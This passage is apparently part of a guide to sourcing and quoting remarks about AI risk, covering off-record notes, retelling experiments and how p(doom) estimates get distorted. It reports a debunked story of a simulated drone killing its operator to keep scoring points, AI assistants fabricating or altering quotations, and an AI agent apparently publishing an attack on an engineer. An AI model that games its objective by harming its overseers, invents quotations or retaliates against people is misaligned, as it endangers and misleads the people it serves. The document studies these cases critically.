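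Memory is less reliable than notes, and Ben might easily forget "though I don't mean extinction" within a few months. Carla's version adds her mistakes to his, and experiments on retelling have found that details are lost as a story passes from person to person. If Ben is willing to talk, the writer should ask him and cite his answer instead.

A second witness helps if the two accounts are independent. Someone who read Ben's notes before being asked about the dinner may be remembering the notes rather than the dinner.

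### Altman's online Q&A

In August 2021, the meetup's organiser, JoshuaFox, invited readers of Alexander's blog to put questions to Altman on Sunday 5 September (*Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup*, 2021). It was Altman's second such session. Its entry in Fox's list of past meetups, *ACX Online Meetups*, has the note "No recording available".

A LessWrong user called p.b. couldn't find out what Altman had said at the first session, so this time p.b. took notes and posted them on the forum. The notes were more than 30 short sentences, many of which condensed an answer several minutes long. They came with a warning that they weren't verbatim, might contain mistakes and left out parts of some answers.

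Sean McCarthy, who had also attended, was alarmed by how much he thought the notes misrepresented Altman. His example was the line that GPT-5, then a hypothetical future model, might be able to pass the Turing test, but that this was probably not worth the effort. McCarthy remembered Altman being asked how far off this was and answering that it was feasible in the near term, but would take a lot of work that was better spent elsewhere. p.b. replied that this was much the same as what was in the notes, and that Altman had mentioned GPT-5 himself.

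Branwen gave a third version, in which Altman said both that OpenAI could pass the test if it spent a few years trying and that a GPT-5 alone could probably do it. All three versions agree that he thought the test was within reach and that OpenAI wasn't planning to aim for it, so a writer could safely report those two points. The accounts differ on how likely GPT-5 was to pass ("might" in the notes, "probably" in Branwen's recollection), so they are poor evidence for a forecast about that model.

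The notes also left out the questions. One reader was troubled by a line about telling GPT to be empathic, which seemed to dismiss the difficulty of alignment. An attendee recalled that Altman was answering a question about how to make AI empathic, and that his answer was much longer than the line in the notes. p.b. also deliberately left out the opening of one of Altman's answers, "Oh, this is a dangerous question", which would have shown readers that he was choosing his words with care.

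McCarthy hadn't taken notes, and he declined to correct the others from memory in case he made the record worse. p.b. revised some lines after other participants commented, and thought the result was accurate for such a short summary.

People also argued about whether p.b. should have posted the notes at all, and that argument continues in *Sam Altman Q and A Notes Aftermath*, which p.b. wrote after the notes came down. Several people remembered a condition that there be no recording or transcript, but they disagreed about whether it applied to the audience's notes. One participant insisted that the introduction to the talk had included an explicit request to keep it off the record. When nobody else remembered those words, he conceded that he didn't remember the phrasing and assumed that nobody had used them. Another commenter found it ironic that only a recording could settle what Altman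 had asked for.

The forum's moderators consulted someone close to Altman, who was confident he would want the post removed. They took it down while they waited for his answer, and p.b. supported the decision. Altman then replied that he liked being able to talk to the community in an "off the record-ish way", and p.b. left the notes down. A writer who cites a surviving line should attribute it to an attendee's notes and mention that the notes came down because Altman preferred it.

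### The closed meeting in London

Raza Habib, co-founder of the London start-up Humanloop, met Altman in May 2023 with about 20 other developers. In *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, Habib called Altman "remarkably open" and listed the main points. According to the dates in Plushcap's *Humanloop on HN*, readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were discussing the post by 31 May and began a second discussion on 3 June because the list had gone. The page still has Habib's introduction, followed by a note that OpenAI had asked for the rest to be removed.

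By then a web archive had saved a copy. Kahn (2023) summarised its contents on 5 June in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout about a huge chips shortage*. Altman had reportedly told the developers that a lack of specialised chips was delaying OpenAI's plans, and that the company would launch no consumer product besides ChatGPT. He had also reportedly said that people had misunderstood his recent public comments about the end of "the era of giant models", and that OpenAI would still build larger models, but only two or three times larger than GPT-4, not millions of times. This clarification is relevant to anyone citing those public comments, but it survives only in another person's account.

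Kahn's article is a good model for citing a single witness. He used "reportedly" eight times, named Habib as the source and stated that neither Habib nor OpenAI had immediately responded to questions. He also kept Altman's remarks separate from Habib's interpretation, which a less careful summary could easily have attributed to Altman. Altman reportedly said that OpenAI was still working out how customers wanted to use ChatGPT's plugins, and Habib concluded that the plugins probably hadn't yet found a market.

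The headline was less careful, because nothing in the article describes a "freakout". Further down, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, says that the blog post showed the power of large technology companies. In the words quoted directly, she treats the chip shortage as a fact and doesn't mention the post. She may well have been right about the shortage, but someone who copied only the quotation would leave out the source of the information.

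OpenAI's request for removal is good evidence that the meeting took place and that the company didn't want the account in public. It doesn't show that every line was accurate, since a company might object to any account of a private conversation, whether faithful or mistaken. Schmidt's apology for his Stanford remark was stronger evidence, because he accepted that he had made the remark.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

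Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The Society's summary, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), includes his story of "one simulated test". In the story, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. When trainers began deducting points for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

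Alignment researchers had long warned of this kind of failure, in which a system finds a harmful way to score well on the goal it was given. A military test would have been striking evidence for their concern, but no such test had happened. The story spread and fell apart in a few days:

- **23–24 May:** The conference took place, with more than 200 delegates.
- **1 June:** Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* brought the story to a wide audience. Insider and Fox News also ran headlines about a military simulation, as Channel 4 later recounted. At 8:37 that evening, Vice put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no actual person had died.
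- **2 June:** At 12:55 in the morning, Vice updated its article again because the Air Force had denied running such a simulation. It made a third update at 7:30, after the Society reported that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Society also added a notice to its website.
- **5 June:** Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, its operator, was checking an Instagram video that had presented the story as real on the day of the correction.

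Vice had asked Hamilton's unit for comment but published before getting an answer. Waiting until the next morning would have prevented the error. Paul Scharre, who has written books on military AI, told DefenseScoop that his first instinct on reading the story was to ask what had actually happened (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*, 2023).

Accounts still differ on whose mistake it was. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quoted a statement from Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, who said it appeared that Hamilton's comments had been "taken out of context". By mid-June the Air Force was blaming "inaccurate reporting", and IEEE Spectrum later attributed the story partly to "a misquote".

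Hamilton said that he misspoke, which suggests that the error was in the talk itself. The Society's summary quotes him as saying, "We were training it in simulation", and later, "We trained the system". If he used those words, Robinson and Bridgewater had good reason to write about a simulated test. He may have introduced the story as hypothetical earlier in the talk, in a sentence that the summary left out, but then he would have had little reason to say that he misspoke. Most likely, he told a hypothetical story as if it had happened, and the journalists reported it faithfully.

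In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), Full Fact concluded only that there was no evidence of the incident as first described, because it couldn't verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run. It also couldn't trace the thought experiment to its origin outside the military.

The first version is still easy to find. Vice's web address contains the original headline, and at least one saved copy of the Society's summary has no correction. Willison (2023) had quoted the summary on his blog on 1 June and handled the correction well. He left the quotation in place and added an update in square brackets directly below it, so anyone who copies the passage is likely to see both.

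Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that retracting a story is far harder than putting one out. He thought some people who already distrusted the military had decided the incident could have happened anyway. Hamilton himself called the outcome plausible, so a writer may cite him for the opinion that a drone could behave this way, but not cite the story as an example of one that did. Scharre offered a milder case, of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing, though a writer should find and cite the original experiment instead of the interview.

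### Von Neumann's "singularity"

Writers on AI often credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the idea of a technological singularity, a point beyond which progress becomes too fast for people to foresee what follows. The source is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that this progress seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life couldn't go on in its familiar form.

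The sentence about the singularity is Ulam's. In the sentence before it, he puts von Neumann's words about the future of science in quotation marks, but he uses none for the singularity. He doesn't date the conversation or make clear which speaker used the word. "Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics for a kind of point near which a function behaves wildly, and either man could have used it. A writer who quotes the sentence should therefore attribute the wording to Ulam and describe the idea as one that came up in a conversation with von Neumann.

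An earlier draft survives among the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). On 30 December 1957, Ulam sent it to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the institute where von Neumann had worked, and said he had written it in haste. The draft already contains the singularity sentence in its final wording. Oppenheimer replied that he wouldn't change a word. He had known von Neumann well, but he was praising the article as a whole and may never have heard the conversation, so his reply doesn't confirm it.

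Ulam wrote more than ten months after von Neumann's death, so von Neumann could not dispute the account the way the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky disputed a prediction that a magazine attributed to him. Ulam also says, in MacTutor's *Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*, that his friend "tended to tell people what they wanted to hear", so even a perfect memory of the conversation might not show how seriously von Neumann took the idea.

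### Consent and the terms of a conversation

Unlike a podcast guest, someone who speaks at a private meeting may have agreed to be heard only by the people in the room. "Off the record" usually means that a journalist may not publish what they are told, but people use the phrase loosely, so it's best to settle before the conversation whether it rules out all use of the information or only use with the speaker's name.

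The Chatham House Rule is more precise. People at a meeting under the rule may use what they learn there, but may not reveal who said it, the speaker's organisation or who else attended. A writer could report that someone at the meeting expected a serious AI accident within ten years, but not that the head of a particular company did. A vague description can also break the rule. If readers know that only two company heads attended, "the head of an AI company" gives them an even chance of guessing the speaker.

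Anyone can test a claim about a training method without knowing who said it, but a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe is weak evidence if readers can't tell whether it came from a leading researcher or someone with no expertise. Compilers of p(doom) tables should therefore leave out anonymous figures.

After the argument over p.b.'s notes, one LessWrong commenter proposed a similar standard. People could still discuss Altman's ideas, but they wouldn't publish a list of his remarks, talk to reporters about them, or title a post "Sam Altman thinks X" if the meetup was their only evidence. The proposal would have protected Altman's privacy. It would also have addressed McCarthy's main complaint by keeping a rough note from becoming a firm statement of Altman's beliefs.

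### Whether to publish notes

The main argument for publishing is that the public has an interest in what powerful people say in private about matters that affect everyone. During the dispute over the notes, one LessWrong commenter argued that any information about Altman's thinking was valuable because he ran an organisation that might bring about the end of the world. Private accounts can also show whether a company says different things to different audiences. Habib reported that Altman said at the London meeting that it would be "a big mistake" to regulate or ban existing models. Altman had recently told Congress that AI could "cause significant harm to the world". The statements are less inconsistent than they sound, because the first was about the models of 2023 and the second was about what the technology might do. People outside the meeting could compare them only because Habib reported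 the private one.

Publishing notes also lets other witnesses correct mistakes. p.b.'s notes improved after participants objected to them. If notes are only shared privately, the people who could correct an error may never see it.

The two main objections to publishing such notes are that errors are hard to retract, as Hamilton discovered, and that people who expect to be quoted will say less. Several LessWrong commenters thought that if Altman had expected public notes, he would have been more guarded or stayed away, and everyone would have learned less about OpenAI. They also wanted researchers and the company to keep trusting each other. Opponents of removing the post replied that a forum shouldn't delete true information to make a powerful man more comfortable, and one moderator still believed the post should have stayed up.

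The objection about guarded speech is strongest for a small meeting with clear terms. It is weaker for an event like Altman's Q&A, which had a public invitation and room for 250 people, though p.b. could still have asked the organiser before posting. One person who had asked for the notes to be taken down later admitted that "we clearly should have been more explicit" about the terms.

A writer with notes of a private remark should normally send the passage to the speaker and ask whether it is accurate and may be used. If the speaker agrees, the notes become checked notes, the best of the four kinds of evidence. If the speaker refuses, the writer should keep any promise of confidentiality and look for a public statement of the same view. If nobody promised confidentiality and the remark bears on public safety, publishing over the speaker's objection can be justified, provided the writer reports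 the objection and says how they know what was said.

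## News reports, summaries and AI assistants as retellings

Once a remark is in print, other writers can repeat it without playing the recording or finding anyone who was there. Most mean to be accurate, but each shortens or rephrases the version in front of them and can't restore what that version left out.

### How a paraphrase becomes a quotation

Suppose a researcher tells a podcast host, "If the labs keep racing, and I really don't know, maybe one in five that we lose control of it." A reporter who has heard the episode writes that the researcher sees a one-in-five chance of losing control of AI if companies keep racing. A second reporter, working from that article, writes that the researcher puts the chance of losing control of AI at 20 per cent. A blogger who wants a quotation then writes that the researcher warned of "a 20 per cent chance of losing control of AI".

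One article left out her doubt, the next left out her condition, and the blogger put quotation marks around a reporter's words. Each version looks only slightly different from the one before it. Every version kept the number because it was the reason for repeating the remark.

When Justin Trudeau was prime minister of Canada, he said of Donald Trump's trade measures, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, which was fair because they quoted only a word he had used. When Radio-Canada later asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, it quoted Trudeau as saying "stupid trade war." Radio-Canada's reviewer thought the mistake probably came from the press reports. The case appears in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

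### Experiments on retelling

Researchers can observe such changes by passing a message along a chain of people. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, did this with 15 chains. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent. Without access to the articles, that person then discussed triclosan with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through the first ten people in each chain.

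In a chain that the researchers present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last, and all three were distorted. People added seven new pieces along the way, and two of these were among the five that remained at the end.

The chains also became less alike. At the start, on average, 53 per cent of what one chain's speaker mentioned was missing from another chain's message, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87 per cent. So if two news reports far removed from the original interview agree closely, their writers probably either went back to the recording or copied from the same article.

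Reassuring statements about triclosan also disappeared faster than alarming ones. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, about 24 per cent of the alarming statements remained at the tenth position, but only 11 per cent of the reassuring ones. Speakers tended to shift the message towards their own opinion, though the correlation was weak (0.25). The participants were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, which may partly explain the drift towards alarm. A remark about AI risk might likewise become more alarming when worried people repeat it, or milder among sceptics.

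According to Penn Today's *Facts fake news how information gets distorted*, a much larger study of 11,000 participants by Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim also found that news becomes more negative as it is retold. The further a story travelled from its source, the more people selected among the facts and added their own interpretations. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) adds that retellings lose factual detail and gain opinion, even when people mean to help.

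Neither of these results separates the effect of retelling from the effect of shortening, since any short version of a long text leaves something out. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) reports an experiment designed to separate the two. Online workers shortened 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, to 64 characters in five steps. Each worker saw only the previous worker's summary, and each abstract went through eight such chains. For comparison, other workers shortened the original abstracts directly to each of the five lengths.

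Summaries from the chains gave the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than summaries of the same length written from the original. Less important details survived relatively well. Of the facts that remained intact in the shortest summaries from the chains, 29 per cent were about the study's participants and 4 per cent were conclusions. In the shortest summaries written from the original, the figures were 14 per cent and 13 per cent.

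One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the relationship reversed once the scientists accounted for smoking and other factors. As the summaries of this abstract got shorter, the distinction became harder to follow, and the last summary in one chain contradicted the study's conclusion. Removing a few words can similarly reverse the meaning of an interview answer that has a condition attached.

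Workers who scored well on a medical quiz lost fewer facts than low scorers when they summarised the original abstracts, but the difference wasn't significant in the chains. An alignment researcher who works from a news report may likewise be unable to tell which condition the reporter dropped.

In experiments on retelling, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that conclusions suffered most, while Moussaïd and colleagues found that every kind of information was about equally likely to disappear. Neither team counted hedges separately, so the belief that words like "maybe" disappear first rests mainly on individual cases, such as the "sort of" missing from most versions of Altman's line about the end of the world.

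### Can reporters avoid this?

Unlike these participants, reporters can replay a recording, copy a sentence exactly and phone the speaker, and they may hear complaints from readers if they get something wrong. Moussaïd and colleagues' participants had to rely on memory, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues disabled copying and pasting. A reporter who returns to the source is more like the workers who summarised the original abstracts, so the gap of 25 points roughly indicates how much going back can help.

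Reporters don't always go back to the source, though, as the story of Hamilton's drone showed. Unlike the participants, they also compete for readers, which gives them a reason to lead with the most alarming line. It can be hard for a reader to tell how an error arose. After the first results of a large American trial of low-fat diets appeared in 2006, press releases and news stories increasingly distorted its cautious findings. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when an article misreports such a trial, its author may have misread the study or copied someone else who had.

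### When language models do the retelling

AI systems now summarise and translate a great deal of text, including text that other AI systems wrote. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when language models, the software behind chatbots, repeatedly process their own output. They took 150 English passages from each of three collections, one of them BBC news articles, and had two small models translate them into another language and back 100 times. Another model then compared the facts in each version with those in the original.

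In one news item, a lorry driver received a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus received a fine of $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 appears in every version that the researchers print, but it changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. Similarly, a probability of "20 per cent" could stay the same through several rewrites while the event changes from losing control of AI to human extinction.

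The damage depended heavily on the language. With one of the models, the news articles lost factual accuracy roughly four times as fast through Thai as through French. Mixing the two models didn't reliably help. Through Thai, the mixture did better than the weaker model alone but worse than the stronger one. Mohamed and colleagues slowed the decline by giving the models stricter instructions and making their word choice less random, but couldn't prevent it.

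Few people would translate an article 100 times, and larger models probably make fewer mistakes in each round, but a single round trip is common. El Cronista reported Pichai's answer to Fridman in Spanish, and anyone who translated its version back into English and added quotation marks would almost certainly misquote him.

### How often AI assistants misquote

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT can produce a quotation by generating likely words, as it does the rest of its answer, so quotation marks don't show that it copied the words from a source. In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. Nieman Lab reported that 13 per cent of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or weren't in the article.

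The BBC and the EBU ran a larger test in May and June 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of the same assistants, and journalists reviewed 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, and sourcing problems were the most common. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation, 12 per cent had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. The rate was 20 per cent for Gemini and 4 per cent for Copilot, which quoted least often.

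The change from 13 to 12 per cent isn't evidence of improvement, because the BBC counted quotations while the EBU counted answers, and one answer can include several quotations. The BBC's own results from both rounds are better evidence that answers improved overall. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent, even though the BBC had used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round.

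The EBU's examples show how different these errors can be. Broadcasters translated some of them into English.

| Quotation in the assistant's answer | What the reviewers found | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A union leader says members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" | She said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" | Reworded |
| EU membership criteria "remain unmet" by Turkey | The criteria "are not up for negotiation" | Meaning changed |
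| Volodymyr Zelensky calls a minerals deal "balanced and fair" | One of his ministers said it | Wrong speaker |
| Viktor Orbán is "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" | The phrase isn't in the cited source | Apparently invented |

The error in the union leader's quotation would be the hardest to catch by reading, because the quotation keeps her meaning and even her figure of £8,000. It appeared under the heading "Key Quotes", next to a council statement that seems to be made up. The assistants also gave readers little warning. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, whereas a person quoting from memory might admit to having forgotten the exact words.

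The EBU was still using these results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reported that a Polish readership research organisation repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026.

Later in 2026, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, they usually answered correctly but sounded just as confident when they were wrong. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and gave the result, 12,210, without allowing for the arrivals on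 1 August itself. The questions were about facts rather than quotations, but an assistant could combine two of a podcast guest's estimates in the same way and credit the guest with a probability they never stated.

The 12 per cent rate therefore applies to free assistants answering questions about the news in mid-2025, and current ones may do better. Questions about podcasts may be harder, since an assistant may have to rely on an automatic transcript that already includes invented text.

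### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent. The agent had apparently responded by publishing an attack on him. According to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, Shambaugh then pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him.

Two days later the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, replaced the article with an apology, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), Fisher admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. The staff had reviewed recent work and found no other cases. Ars Technica later fired Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, who had co-written the article.

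Edwards said he had been working from bed with a fever. According to Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he had tried to use an experimental AI tool to "extract relevant verbatim source material". OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says ChatGPT was also involved. Software wrote the entry's summary, so that detail needs another source.

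Edwards was an AI reporter, and his employer had spent years covering the dangers of relying on AI. Knowing about the problem didn't prevent the mistake, but searching the source material for each quotation probably would have. The error was discovered within days because the person quoted saw the article and objected. A podcast guest may never see a footnote in a policy report, so an invented quotation there could go unnoticed for years.

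### Working from a retelling

Writers should never copy a quotation from a secondary text as if they had checked the words themselves. If they have only a news report, they can paraphrase the remark and name the report or, if the wording matters, quote the remark and say that the quotation comes from the report.

Headlines are best treated as unsourced, because someone other than the reporter often writes them and they rarely have room for a condition. The headlines about Pichai's confession and Altman's "freakout" both went beyond their articles. If an article supports its headline's claim, a writer can cite the article's text instead.

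An assistant can be a quick way to find an interview, but any quotation it supplies needs checking against the recording. It helps to ask for the episode and time and then open the recording or the show's transcript, because the source an assistant cites may not contain the words. If searching the transcript for the whole quotation finds nothing, a name or number from it may work. Someone who searched the BBC's article for "drastic pay reductions" would have found nothing, but searching for "£8,000" would have led them to what the union leader actually said. Asking another assistant is a poor substitute for checking the recording, since both may have drawn on the same faulty article.

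A retelling is good enough for a passing mention that doesn't depend on the wording. It is also the right source when the retelling itself is the subject, for example in a study of what newspaper readers learned about Hinton's views in 2023.

A good summary can even be easier to learn from than the original. In a separate analysis, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that summaries written from the best text of the previous step preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as summaries written from the original abstract. The main exceptions were the summarized study's conclusion and the basic description of what it had examined. Similarly, a careful summary may be enough to learn what an interview covered and how the guest argued, but the guest's conclusion is worth checking at the source.

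## How spoken probability estimates become p(doom) figures

Many of the probabilities repeated this way end up in Wikipedia's *P(doom)* article, whose table listed 30 people in March 2026 and 39 by November. The people listed did not all answer the same question, and some of their figures changed before reaching the table, but readers will naturally compare the figures as if the question had been the same.

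### What a probability has to specify

Before citing someone's probability estimate, a writer should know what event it covers, over what period and under what conditions, and whether the speaker has adjusted it for other people's opinions. In conversation, speakers often leave out at least one of these details.

Speakers mean different events by "doom", so two people can give the same number and still disagree, as *Taboo P(doom)* points out. They can also agree while giving different numbers. In an invented exchange under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Alice puts doom at 90 per cent, meaning that humanity loses control of its future, and Bob puts it at 5 per cent, meaning that AI kills everyone. Bob actually thinks a loss of control is 95 per cent likely and accepts that risk in order to build AI, but Alice comes away believing he thinks it is 5 per cent likely.

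The period an estimate covers can matter just as much. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* described people who don't expect today's language models to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) but think AGI will be hard to align when it does come. They could give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030.

To see how much a missing condition can matter, suppose a podcast host asks what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, and the guest says, "Fifty-fifty that it ends in catastrophe." She also thinks superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century, and that the risk from AI without it is negligible. Her overall probability for the century has two parts, one for each possibility:

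P(doom) = P(doom if superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(doom if none) × P(none)

= 0.5 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.25

A table that prints 50 per cent beside her name doubles her unconditional estimate of 25 per cent. It also makes her look more pessimistic than someone with an unconditional estimate of 30 per cent, when she is slightly less so. If she thought weaker AI carried a 4 per cent risk, that would add two percentage points and bring her total to 27 per cent.

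A person's p(doom) depends on the period it covers and on whether it assumes that AGI arrives. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. Someone who shared those estimates, and thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe almost at once, would have a p(doom) of 12.5 per cent by 2027, 25 per cent by 2034 and 37.5 per cent by 2045. They could honestly answer "What's your p(doom)?" with any of these figures, or with the 50 per cent that assumes AGI arrives.

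The difference between an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate matters most to people who combine figures. If ten researchers each lower their own estimate because the same famous sceptic disagrees with them, anyone who averages the adjusted figures counts the sceptic's opinion ten times.

Sometimes the interviewer's question specifies the event and the period. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes an interviewer who asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she would die from AI before 2100. Off the top of her head, she said "like 20 percent or something". The question is unusually clear, but it asks about her own death, not human extinction. AI could kill her in a disaster that most people survive, or she could die of something else before AI killed everyone. A compiler who listed her 20 per cent as an extinction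 estimate would therefore misreport her answer.

### Five figures that changed

Five of the best-known figures changed in different ways.

| Speaker | What the speaker said | What others printed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | More than 50% on his own view, 10 to 20% after weighing other people's | "more than 50 percent" | Half the answer dropped |
| Jan Leike | "That's probably the range I would give too" | "more than 10% less than 90%", as his words | Interviewer's number assigned to the guest |
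| Dario Amodei | 10 to 25% that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10 to 25% that AI "could destroy humanity" | Event replaced |
| Yann LeCun | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | Below 0.01% | Comparison turned into a number |
| Yoshua Bengio | "around, like, 20 percent", from several inputs | 50%, and later 20% | Inputs lost, or one of them printed as the total |

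### Hinton's two estimates

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a question-and-answer session with Hinton in June 2024. About 38 minutes into the video, he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 per cent, but he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He added that a plausible figure that took account of everyone he knew was "sort of 10 to 20%".

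Several writers cite only the first figure. *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, a list of references for an online video, takes it from a post on X. *In partial defence of p(doom)* also omits the second figure, and it changes the event from an existential threat to "killing everyone on the planet". The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* labels the figure more carefully. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* introduces it as one of Hinton's "personal estimates", and *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!* calls it his "independent personal assessment". Both labels are accurate, but few readers would guess from them that he gave a much lower number in the next sentence.

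News reports tend to use only the second figure. In December, the Guardian article *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported that Hinton saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within three decades. He had given the same range in June, without the three-decade timeframe, although the headline suggests that he had just become more worried.

Hinton's range of 10 to 20 per cent has since appeared with other events and conditions. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* describes it as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years "if unregulated". The technology site TechSpot quotes him giving it as the chance that AI systems "will take over", which people might survive. According to the podcast Keen On America, he has explained that the number means "nobody's got a clue what's going to happen", except that the risk is more than 1 per cent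 and less than 99. A calculation that uses his range therefore shouldn't assume he had ruled out 5 or 40 per cent.

A writer can avoid the problem by reporting both parts of Hinton's answer. In June 2024, he personally put the risk above 50 per cent, but at 10 to 20 per cent after taking other people's opinions into account. A writer with room for only one figure should use the lower estimate, which is his overall judgement, unless the point is to show where his own reasoning led.

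The METR video is much weaker evidence for someone else's estimate than for Hinton's own. Earlier in it, Hinton put Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster at "99.999" per cent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* corrects him in a note, adding that so many nines would be "an insane degree of confidence".

### The range that Leike accepted

Jan Leike was leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence when Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, in an episode published in August 2023. Wiblin asked for his p(doom), which he explained as the probability of "a very bad outcome from AI". Leike didn't think the question was useful. He said his answer would depend more on his mood than on any property of the world, and that an accurate figure would have to account for a huge number of possible futures. He thought it was more important to ask how people could improve the outcome.

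Wiblin then gave his own guess of more than 10 per cent and less than 90. He said that was high enough to make the work important but not so high that there was no hope, and that a more exact figure wouldn't affect his daily decisions. "Yeah," Leike replied. "That's probably the range I would give too."

The source list for the video about terrified scientists prints "it's more than 10% less than 90%" under Leike's name, although Wiblin said it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* more accurately prints Wiblin's words in brackets before Leike's reply, but it leaves out Leike's objection to the question. The misattribution to Leike is milder than the one to Pichai, who never accepted the number that Bardoonii attributed to him. Leike did accept the range, so "Leike agreed with his interviewer's range of 10 to 90 per cent" is a fair report.

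Both men used the range to avoid being more precise, so it would be a mistake to take the midpoint and say that Leike thought the odds were even. Just after accepting the range, Leike said that alignment was tractable and that his team's approach was "pretty likely going to work".

Wikipedia cites a Fast Company article for Leike's figure. Best of AI's *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric* (2023), which summarises the article, dates it to 7 December 2023. That is about four months after the interview, which may well have been where Fast Company found the range. By November 2026 Wikipedia's table dated the figure to 12 July 2023, apparently because somebody swapped the day and the month. The rows for two other people who appear in the same article have the December date. The July date is before the episode came out, so if it were right, the article must have had another source, and Leike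 might have been agreeing to a number already in print.

### Amodei's catastrophe

On the Logan Bartlett Show in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. His estimate included both misuse of AI by people and governments and failures of the technology itself. That December, the New York Times reported only that he put his p(doom) between 10 and 25 per cent.

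In 2024, Axios reported that Amodei saw a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI "could destroy humanity". It then quoted his remark, from the same podcast, that otherwise things would go "really, really great". "Destroy humanity" suggests that most people would die, but a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation might leave most alive. Read literally, "could" also makes the estimate a claim about what AI will be capable of, and the chance that it *will* destroy humanity might be much lower. Two years later, Scribner described the same range as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which is closer to what Amodei said.

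Amodei's 25 per cent estimate in September 2025 was for an even vaguer event, which Axios described as things going "really, really badly". His estimate had not necessarily risen, because 25 per cent was already the top of his earlier range and he may have had a different event in mind.

### LeCun's asteroid and Bengio's inputs

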